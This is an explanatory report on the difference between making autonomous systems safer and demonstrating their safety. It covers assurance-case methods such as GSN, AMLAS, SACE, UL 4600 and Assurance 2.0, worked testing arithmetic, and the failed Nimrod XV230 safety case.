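# Assurance and ensurance in autonomous systems

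## What assurance, ensurance and insurance mean

Ensurance means making a system safer, and assurance means using evidence and argument to show other people that they have good reason to trust it. The difference matters particularly for autonomous systems, which make decisions a person would otherwise make. A company may build a safe system but have no way to convince a regulator that it is safe, or it may convince the regulator that an unsafe system is safe.

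Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on a city's pavements. Its engineers add a second brake so that the robot can still stop if the main brake fails. Adding the brake is ensurance. They load the robot with shopping, run it down a wet ramp and measure the stopping distance. This is assessment, the work of finding out how safe a system is, whether or not anyone outside the company sees the result. The company then writes a report for the city, with the measurements and the reasons for thinking that the brakes will not both fail at once. This report is assurance. Finally, the company buys a liability policy, which is insurance. It pays for harm after it happens and changes who bears the loss, but it does not make the robot stop any sooner.

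Rules for delivery robots combine assurance, ensurance and insurance in different ways. Under Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a delivery robot must have a brake that brings it to a controlled stop, and its owner must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. The section doesn't require a brake test or a safety report. In Washington DC, every company with a permit first had to pass a field test of how its robots behave around pedestrians with disabilities, according to the city's transport department, DDOT. For the first three months, each company may run at most 25 robots, in zones of up to one square mile. The cap limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do while evidence about the robots' safety is still limited.

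### Two meanings of ensurance

"Ensurance" is a rare word, and the few people who use it disagree about what it means. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses it to mean directly improving the safety of a system or operation. Its example is a design change that adds a different means of performing a safety function, like the robot's second brake. The paper distinguishes ensurance from two other roles that safety activities play. Assessment improves knowledge about safety, and assurance demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in ensurance or assessment.

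*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), defines ensurance differently, as a guarantee. According to the guide, ensurance is "not really a word, but does get used", and assurance guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety.

The two meanings of ensurance can classify the same activity differently. For Rae and Alexander, a second brake is ensurance even if it sometimes fails, because it lowers the risk. It isn't ensurance under the other definition, which requires a guarantee. Conversely, an auditor might check that the robot's developers followed their own procedures. This work is usually called quality assurance, but Dstl says it is strictly speaking ensurance, because it gives a form of guarantee that people followed the process. It isn't ensurance in Rae and Alexander's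 sense, because the audit doesn't change the robot. The rest of this report uses Rae and Alexander's meaning, because safety engineers can rarely guarantee anything but routinely make improvements, so a word for improvement is more useful.

The labels describe what an activity does, and one activity can serve several purposes. Rae and Alexander give the example of an engineer who tries to construct a formal mathematical proof that a design meets its safety requirements. The attempt is assurance because the engineer wants to convince somebody. But the engineer may get stuck because a requirement is ambiguous or the design contains a bug. The engineer has then learned something about the system (assessment), and if the team repairs the bug, the system becomes safer (ensurance), so the failed attempt improves safety more than a successful proof would have.

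This only works if the people doing it are willing to find problems. Dstl advises developers to look for evidence against their own system, and says that a team which finds none has probably not looked hard enough. A team that treats its tests purely as a demonstration can become more confident without learning anything more about the system, as happened before the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

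### Why autonomous systems are hard to vouch for

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for the assurance of robots and autonomous systems, defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property" and autonomy as "the capability to make decisions free from human control". It reserves "autonomous" for machines that have a very large range of options and operate in an open environment, such as a public road, with considerable uncertainty about their surroundings, so a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is only automatic.

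A hazard, in the same glossary, is a state of the system from which ordinary events and actions can lead to an accident. For example, a robot rolling towards a crossing with a dead brake is a hazard, and the accident is the collision that may follow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a slightly narrower definition, which counts only circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. They also point out that removing one hazard can introduce another. A fire suppression system reduces the danger of fire, but its own failure is a new hazard. Some risk therefore remains even after every protective measure. This is called the residual risk, and somebody has to accept it.

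The size of that risk depends on where the machine works. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds or airspace, for which the designers built the system. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Its domain is limited to traffic jams on motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Evidence from inside a domain is of little use for predicting what happens outside it, and Dstl warns against expecting a vehicle designed for American interstates to do well on British country roads.

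Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks the specification against the real need. If the specification says that the delivery robot must stop within one metre, verification means measuring whether it does, and validation means judging whether one metre is short enough on a pavement full of small children. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can in principle carry out verification with perfect accuracy. This is not true of validation, because it depends on assumptions about the world outside the machine, and stating those assumptions properly is often the most error-prone part of the whole process.

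Autonomy makes both assurance and ensurance harder. People want autonomous systems because they can cope with situations nobody listed in advance, but this also means nobody can specify everything they should do. In conventional software, engineers break a broad aim into precise smaller requirements and test each one. With machine learning, as Dstl explains, part of the requirement is in the training data. The instruction "slow down near obstacles" may exist only as many examples of slowing down, from which the developers hope the system has learned the general rule. Even when developers can write a precise requirement, the system may not always meet it. Werling and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rule that a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. They say that rigorous enough testing will always find violations.

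More testing is not enough to establish very low failure rates. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers don't need that much testing because their engineers understand almost completely how the critical parts work, so the tests only have to confirm that understanding. Engineers have no comparable understanding of a neural network with millions of learned numerical weights.

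### How assurance and ensurance come to compete

Assurance and ensurance both serve safety, but there is a trade-off between them because they draw on the same budget. An engineer who spends a month writing up evidence does not spend that month improving the brakes, and Dstl says that more assurance takes more evidence and costs more.

Werling and colleagues describe how engineers face this choice in practice. When a simulation puts the estimated risk above the permitted level, the team can change the design, or it can collect more data and replace cautious assumptions in the model with measured values. Either may bring the estimate under the limit, but only the design change makes the car safer. The data may show that the car was already safer than the model assumed. In their worked example, which uses illustrative figures, something from the next lane partly blocks the car's path, and the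 estimated injury rate is about ten times the limit for all situations combined. The analysis shows that speed is the main source of risk and that more accurate control of the car would hardly help. The team rejects a lower general speed limit because drivers could then seldom use the system, and instead caps the difference in speed between the car and the neighbouring lane. Assessment and improvement therefore don't simply compete for the budget, since the assessment helped the engineers identify which improvement was worth paying for.

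Safety work can still consist largely of paperwork. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 safety professionals every month for half a year, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours observing work in the field. The professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and social tasks. The researchers did not find work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. This was a small study of workplace safety, and designers of autonomous vehicles may divide their time differently. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, give a reason to expect the pattern elsewhere. They argue that the activities organisations label as safety work are primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of their purpose.

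Ensurance can also take the place of some assurance. Suppose the delivery robot steers with a neural network that nobody fully understands, and the engineers add a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that watches the robot and stops it when something comes too close. If the city has strong grounds to trust the monitor, it can ask for less proof about the network. Bloomfield and Rushby favour putting simple, well-understood guards like this around the parts that use AI, and keeping the components that need the highest assurance as small as possible. Dstl accepts the idea but says people still need some confidence in the network, because a robot that its monitor keeps stopping is of little use.

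The saving can be large. Werling and colleagues take a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), which brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The researchers estimate each sensor's failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two, so that a perfect record does not pass for a perfect sensor. This gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake only when two or more sensors miss together, and if their misses are independent the probability of that is

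p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one encounter in 90,000. A tester who treated the whole car as a sealed box would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a single failure to reach the same estimate. The redundant design has cut the necessary data about 100-fold.

The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause, such as heavy spray, blinded two of them together in one encounter in 10,000, a braking failure would be about nine times as likely as the formula predicts, and a run of 1,000 encounters would fail to reveal the problem nine times out of ten. Using different types of sensor, with software trained on separate data, makes the assumption more believable, but it still has to be justified. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop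 with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, whose list of evidence includes tests showing that a robot's AI and its safety system are independent of each other. Adding a monitor or a spare sensor thus reduces the proof that each part needs, but requires proof that the parts will not fail together.

The remaining conflict arises because evidence describes the system that the engineers tested, and every improvement changes that system slightly. The second brake makes the delivery robot heavier and alters its wiring, so the old stopping distances no longer apply and the city's report describes the robot as it was before the change. AI developers face this problem constantly, and Dstl tells them to test again whenever they change the data, the algorithm or the computing hardware.

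The Boeing 787 shows what can happen when safety evidence doesn't match the final design. In November 2006 the company that made the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that the failure would not spread to other cells. In January 2013 it did spread, in two aircraft within ten days. Rae and Alexander cite the US accident investigators' finding that the test had used a development battery without the final, certified design. The test had other flaws, so repeating it on the finished battery might not have revealed the problem. They also describe how the approval process discouraged people from raising new problems, because doing so threatened to undo a slow and expensive sign-off. A manufacturer in that position has a reason to leave out a known improvement, because its approval covers the existing design.

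Nobody has a formula for how much assurance is enough for a given risk, and Dstl calls this an unanswered question. Its guide warns that with too little assurance, people may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, losing the good it could have done. For example, if a robot's brake report is missing, a city that doesn't ask for one could let a dangerous robot onto the pavement, while a city that requires one could keep a safe robot in the depot.

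## How an assurance case is built

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without it, a city official who receives a robot's brake measurements would have to work out why they mean that the robot is safe on a crowded pavement.

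The owner of a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a warehouse might want to convince the warehouse's safety manager that the vehicle is safe enough to run among the staff. It moves at 2 metres per second, about the speed of a slow jog, and uses a neural network to find people in its camera images.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The case starts with a claim, a statement that can be true or false. Here the top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate in this warehouse. This is too broad to test, so the owner supports it with narrower claims, for example that the vehicle detects people in time and that its brakes work. The owner keeps dividing the claims until evidence, such as a brake test report, can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels, such as "the vehicle is safe because we have dealt with every hazard on this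 list".

A case also needs context, which specifies where its claims hold: these aisles, this lighting, a top speed of 2 m/s and only trained staff on the floor. An assumption is a statement accepted without support, for example that the floor is dry. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to. A wet floor could therefore undermine all the claims about braking, stopping distance and detection range.

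Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. It presents the case as a diagram in which solid arrows link claims to their support and hollow arrows link them to their context. GSN forbids loops, so a claim can't support itself. The other common notation is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes only those three elements and lets authors omit the argument where the reasoning is obvious. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses a variant of CAE in which an assumption becomes a "side claim" that needs evidence like any other claim.

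| Part of the case | Warehouse example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle detects people in time to stop | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Reasoning | Deal with each hazard in turn | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| Evidence | Brake test report | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Context | These aisles, at up to 2 m/s | Context element | Text within the claim |
| Assumption | The floor is dry | Oval marked "A" | Side claim, in Bloomfield and Rushby's variant |

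A diagram in either notation lets a sceptical reader see exactly which step of an argument to challenge, but it doesn't make the argument true. The GSN standard states this limit explicitly, and the British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case that missed the hazards.

### From the hazard to a detection requirement

The main hazard is that the vehicle is moving towards a person and no longer has room to stop. Suppose it takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, its stopping distance is

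d = vt + v²/2a = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 2 m.

A two-metre gap is enough only if the person stands still. The vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 2.1 m. If dust on the floor cuts the braking rate to 1.5 m/s², the gap must be 4.9 m. The owner therefore requires the camera system to detect any person in the vehicle's path from at least 5 m away.

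This requirement does not protect someone who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead. A better detector would not help, because the rack blocks the camera's view. So the owner slows the vehicle to 1 m/s near the ends of racks, which shortens its stopping distance to 0.75 m. The speed limit is ensurance, and the owner discovered the need for it by trying to write the argument.

The owner also has to decide how many people the detector may miss. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers the same question for a car that must obey stop signs. It suggests starting from the number of signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then using the number of signs over that distance to calculate the permitted failure rate per sign. Suppose the warehouse vehicle meets someone in its path 20 times a day and the detector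 may miss one person in 1,000. It would then miss someone about every 50 days. People often step aside, so not every miss would cause an injury, but few safety managers would accept that rate.

The owner adds a fallback, a laser scanner that applies the brakes whenever anything comes too close. If the scanner also fails in one encounter in 1,000, and its failures are independent of the camera's, both fail together in one encounter in a million. That is once in about 137 years for a single vehicle but once every 500 days for a fleet of 100, and somebody has to accept that residual risk. The case must also support the claim of independence, since a stack of boxes could hide a crouching worker from both sensors.

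### AMLAS and the case for the detector

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot inspect and measure it as they would a brake. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives developers a method for building the part of the case that covers machine learning. Its six stages run alongside development, and if one fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template argument with their own documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

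In stage 1, the team writes down what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, without mentioning machine learning. For the warehouse vehicle, these requirements are the 5 m detection range and the limit of one miss in 1,000. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 m of it, place it within 1.2 m of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. False alarms also affect safety, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

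In Stage 2, engineers turn these needs into numerical targets for training and testing the model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, in good conditions and in rain, fog and glare. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it places them. A model could reach this score while doing poorly on one of these measures, so the developers must show that any model reaching it also meets the original safety requirements.

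It is easy to get this translation wrong by treating misses as independent. If they were, a detector that finds a person in 95% of frames would miss three frames in a row once in 8,000 times, well below one in 1,000. But frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a network that misses a worker in a dark coat in the first frame will probably miss the same worker in the next two.

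Stage 3 covers the data, which Paterson and colleagues judge by four properties:

- **Relevance:** the pictures resemble what the vehicle's own camera will record. Images of German roads, for instance, contain signs that a car in Britain will never meet.
- **Accuracy:** people have labelled the pictures correctly, marking the whole of an object even where something hides part of it.
- **Balance:** the data contain enough examples of each kind of object, including the rare ones.
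- **Completeness:** the data cover the conditions in which the model must work.

Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. The stop-sign example lists six conditions, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which gives up to 1,728 combinations. The imagined team finds too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic pictures and must then show that they are a fair substitute for real ones.

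In stage 4 the developers train many candidate models, test them on data set aside for testing, and record why they chose one. Several models may meet the requirements but differ in how they balance misses against false alarms. A detector that stops a warehouse vehicle for every shadow would miss very few people, but the staff might soon switch it off.

Stage 5 is verification, which tests the model on data that other people have collected and the developers have not used. Paterson and colleagues want the people collecting the data to seek out difficult conditions, such as a combination of fog, poor light and a half-hidden sign. Testers can also increase the fog step by step until the model no longer meets its requirement, and compare that level with the worst fog they expect. For some models, a mathematical proof can show that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will alter the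 answer, though Paterson and colleagues say these techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

Difficult pictures are good for finding weaknesses, but they contain far more fog and crouching than the warehouse does. So the owner needs a second set of tests, matched to normal work, to estimate how often the detector will fail in ordinary use.

### How many failure-free tests are enough

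Suppose that the detector misses each person with probability p, and that each test encounter is independent of the others. The probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The owner wants enough tests that a detector right at the permitted limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For one miss in 1,000, p is 0.001 and the owner needs 2,995 tests without a miss. Allowing for a single miss raises the number to about 4,740. Testing the camera and scanner together to show one failure in a million would take about three million encounters, so the owner would rather test them separately and argue that they fail independently. By the same arithmetic, showing that a car rarely kills anyone requires an enormous number of miles of driving.

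"95% confidence" means that a detector at the limit would fail this test 95% of the time. It is often misread as a 95% probability that the detector being tested is good. Even a good detector can easily fail the test. One that misses only one person in 3,000, a third of the rate the requirement allows, has just a 37% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a detector would need to miss no more than about one person in 58,000. An owner who relies on this test alone must either build a detector far better than necessary or risk rejecting one that is good enough.

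The formula also fails if the tests aren't independent. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames are only 100 seconds of video, possibly of one person under one lamp. Using volunteers is better, but suppose the owner sends 60 of them past the vehicle about 50 times each. If the detector always sees or always misses a given volunteer, the owner has only 60 independent tests. A perfect result then rules out only miss rates above about one in 20, which is 50 times the limit the owner wanted.

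The tests must also be representative. Suppose 5% of real encounters involve a crouching worker, and the detector misses one in ten of these workers but nobody else. It would miss five people in every 1,000, five times the limit, yet pass any number of tests with standing volunteers. A representative set of 2,995 encounters would include about 150 crouching workers, and the detector would miss about 15 of them. It is much harder to know which encounters are representative on public roads. John Rushby, on a page at SRI International, describes hearing of one collection of scenarios in which 26 covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while 5,287 were needed to cover the other half.

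Engineers can also go wrong by testing until the result looks right. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures along the way are ignored, so the claim has to be that it passed N in succession and that no other failures occurred. If the detector misses someone and the engineers retrain it, the count goes back to zero. They also need to test it on new encounters, because otherwise they may only have fitted the network to the test.

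Even a perfect result applies only to the detector that the owner tested, so stage 6 of AMLAS covers deployment. The computer on a vehicle is often smaller than the one used for training, and engineers may have to store the network's weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues want engineers to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's own hardware. They also want monitoring for as long as the system is in use, partly because new hazards can appear. In one medical application of AMLAS, people discovered during deployment that a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had listed during design.

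AMLAS has mainly been used on perception and prediction models trained on labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to set precise safety metrics, how to justify data requirements and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. A team can therefore complete all six stages without a settled method for deciding whether 0.90 was the right score.

### What SACE and UL 4600 add

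Even with a perfect person detector, the warehouse vehicle could locate a worker correctly and still swerve into a rack. York's SACE method (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) therefore covers the whole machine, and AMLAS supplies the part of the case about its learned components. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes SACE's eight phases.

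The first four phases define what safe behaviour means. The team describes the operating context and identifies hazardous scenarios. McDermid and colleagues note that the same robot can have different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home. The team then writes a "safe operating concept", an abstract account of how the vehicle is meant to stay safe in normal operation and when something goes wrong, and turns it into safety requirements.

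Phase 5 checks the design as engineers divide it into parts, and phase 6 works upwards from possible failures, such as an undetected person or a lost radio link, to their effects on the vehicle. Phase 7 deals with what happens when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. Stopping, the obvious response, can create a new hazard, for example when a pallet vehicle stops in front of a fire exit as the alarm sounds. Phase 8 tests the complete system in simulation and in real scenarios.

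The approach can be used before there is anything to test. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws on SACE for trains that are still only a concept, so that a company can judge whether the idea is feasible before it invests heavily.

SACE and AMLAS offer guidance on how to build an assurance case, while UL 4600 is a standard that requires one. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which adds driverless trucks. According to the scope statement in ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard covers the principles, tools and lifecycle processes for building and evaluating a safety argument. It assumes that nobody supervises the driving or is ready to take over, but the case must still consider how other people affect safety, including a mechanic's mistakes during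 maintenance.

ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that the first edition required a claim-based safety case covering essentially everything needed for the argument, and included long lists of prompts to stop authors from overlooking a topic. According to ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition revised the requirements on hazards, sensors and object tracking, and added a requirement that occupants can get out safely whenever they ask.

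McDermid and colleagues observe that standards of this kind generally set goals and describe assessment methods only in broad terms. A company that follows UL 4600 must propose a figure, such as one miss in 1,000, and defend it. This makes the standard flexible enough for new designs. However, two companies can satisfy the same prompt with evidence of very different strength, and much depends on who reviews it.

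### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they can easily notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make them search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim well enough, for example that the owner tested last year's network. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of the vehicle failing to detect a worker. The team must show that each doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or knowingly accept it as a residual risk. They keep a record of each doubt and their response in the case, so that a reviewer with the same worry can see how they dealt with it.

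Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter set of rules for the whole argument. In an ordinary case, the supporting claims may make the conclusion only likely. Under Assurance 2.0, they should guarantee it wherever possible. Suppose the owner argues that the vehicle is safe because the engineers have dealt with collisions, falling loads and battery fires. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be a fourth hazard. The owner has to add a side claim that the list contains every hazard that matters, and support it with a hazard analysis. If that analysis is weak, the reader can now see where the argument is weak.

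To leave less room for bad reasoning, Assurance 2.0 permits only five kinds of step:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one claim for each hazard.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with another that implies it.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for instance by turning "detects people reliably" into "misses at most one person in 1,000".
- **Calculation** derives a value from other values, as with the stopping distance.
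- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to an observation.

The evidence itself must distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The score is near zero when the evidence is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. For example, a good detector that misses one person in 58,000 has a 99.8% chance of getting through a 100-person demonstration without a miss, but a bad one that misses one in 1,000 still has a 90% chance. A demonstration without a miss therefore scores only about 0.05, and a visitor might be very impressed by it but learn almost nothing about the detector. With 2,995 people and no misses, the score is about 0.9. Bloomfield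 and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such scores, since the probabilities are hard to know, but they think asking the question informally helps.

Their standard for finishing is "indefeasibility". The team must have searched thoroughly for doubts and dealt with every one it found, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. One way to search is to ask a separate team for a countercase, an argument that the vehicle is unsafe. The second team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

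Confidence in an assurance case is still hard to measure. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the team is 95% sure of each, it should be only 36% sure that all of them are true. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Assurance 2.0 avoids some of the difficulty by keeping the logic simple, but people must still judge how sure they are of each claim. In 2020 its creators reported some success using it to train engineers and in research projects. These results are a reason to try the method, but they don't show that systems assured this way have fewer accidents.

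### Process evidence and product evidence

Process evidence concerns how people built the vehicle, for example that they reviewed the code, followed a standard and trained the staff who labelled the pictures. Product evidence comes from the vehicle itself, such as its measured stopping distance or its record over 2,995 encounters. AMLAS calls for both.

Product evidence is more direct, but it depends on process evidence. Test results mean little unless the labels were correct and the tested software is the software now running on the vehicle, and only good records of the process can show that. Process evidence can also justify more confidence from the same tests. A system that has run without failing has, on that record alone, only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. Rushby describes a result in probability theory that if the quality of a system's design and construction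 gives 90% confidence that it contains no faults, and it has handled m demands without failing, one can be reasonably confident that it will handle about 10m more.

In the warehouse, 3,000 perfect encounters alone would justify only weak confidence in the next 150 days, but adding the process evidence would justify reasonable confidence in about the next four years. This applies only to something that might plausibly be free of faults. Engineers could make that claim for the software in a simple laser scanner, but hardly for a neural network that they expect to miss one person in 1,000. The process evidence is therefore most useful for the fallback, which is another reason to have one.

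Process evidence is little help when the requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain manoeuvres. According to Rushby, Boeing first designed it to act only when one sensor measured a steep angle to the oncoming air and another measured high g-forces. Boeing later removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could activate MCAS in routine flight, as seems to have happened in two fatal crashes. As far as Rushby knows, the software did what its requirements specified, so more evidence that programmers had followed their coding standard would not have revealed the danger.

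Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, see this as the general pattern in modern aviation. They trace the errors behind modern aircraft accidents to the requirements, the hazard analysis or the description of the environment, and attribute no accident to a failure to check that software met its requirements. The warehouse owner should therefore worry at least as much about whether 5 m is the right distance as about whether the detector achieves it.

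### Where machine learning weakens the argument

In conventional assurance, engineers first describe the environment, decide what the system should do, identify hazards and write safety requirements. They then check those requirements against the hazards, specify a design and verify that the finished system conforms to it. The assurance case connects all of these steps.

Machine learning weakens several of the links. Part of the requirement is now in the training data, and engineers can't verify a neural network by understanding its design. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers must fall back on methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), which provide "very low confidence".

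General-purpose AI models cause problems even earlier in the process, because their makers often don't know where other companies will use them and so can't describe the environment or list its hazards. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), much of the existing work on assurance is hard to apply to models that drive by combining camera images with language instructions. The paper also lists several attempts to have language models write assurance cases or suggest defeaters. A suggested defeater is useful if a person can check it, but a fluent machine-written argument could make confirmation bias worse.

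Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, ask how these systems could reach a level of integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument and propose extensions to conventional methods. They conclude that these extensions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps if engineers combine them in one framework. Looking at the causes of uncertainty is sensible because different uncertainties need different remedies. For example, more test encounters reduce the uncertainty about how often the detector misses standing workers, but do nothing about a hazard that nobody has listed.

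Bloomfield and Rushby also think AI assurance can go wrong by addressing the wrong risks, by addressing the right risks with methods that are too weak, or by failing to explain its claims to the public. To address the last problem, they recommend a short "sentencing statement" that tells users why a system is considered safe and under what conditions. The warehouse staff are unlikely to read a case with hundreds of claims, but they need to know that it assumes a dry floor.

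The run-time monitors that Bloomfield and Rushby favour work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. The laser scanner doesn't need to recognise people, because in a warehouse the vehicle can safely stop for almost anything. On a motorway, an unnecessary stop can cause a crash, so a monitor has to distinguish a plastic bag from a child, which again seems to need machine learning.

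## Nimrod XV230: a safety case that missed the hazards

The Nimrod was a crewed aircraft, but its loss is relevant to autonomous systems because it is a well-documented failure of a safety case. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led a two-year inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

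### Fuel next to a hot pipe

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the last minutes of the flight. The crew had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds they received a fire warning and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. The crew could not have put the fire out, because they couldn't reach the burning part of the fuselage and it had no automatic fire suppression.

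The heat came from a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another. The duct let the crew shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). It ran close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling. Nobody can be certain, because enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

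The Review's executive summary traces the danger to three design decisions: fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to the hot-air system in about 1979, and installing permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Ensurance would have meant keeping the fuel away from the heat, for example by moving the duct. Fire suppression in the bay would also have been ensurance, since it might have saved the aircraft even if a fire had started. A safety case could only help by making somebody notice that the aircraft needed a change and giving them grounds to insist on it.

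### How the safety case went wrong

The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The MOD's project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

According to the Review, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards had both labels, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. BAE Systems had therefore listed this danger but had not properly assessed it.

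QinetiQ and the project team could have caught the omission. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, didn't read them carefully. It later rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

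According to Army Technology, the head of that team, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". Yet the hazard analysis had graded an explosion there as "improbable", Army Technology adds.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have objected to the safety case, but they were not consulted. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), says that none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base, RAF Kinloss, helped to write it and very few knew it existed. The manufacturers took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds, and the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility for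 failings in how the company applied its own procedures, and apologises for them.

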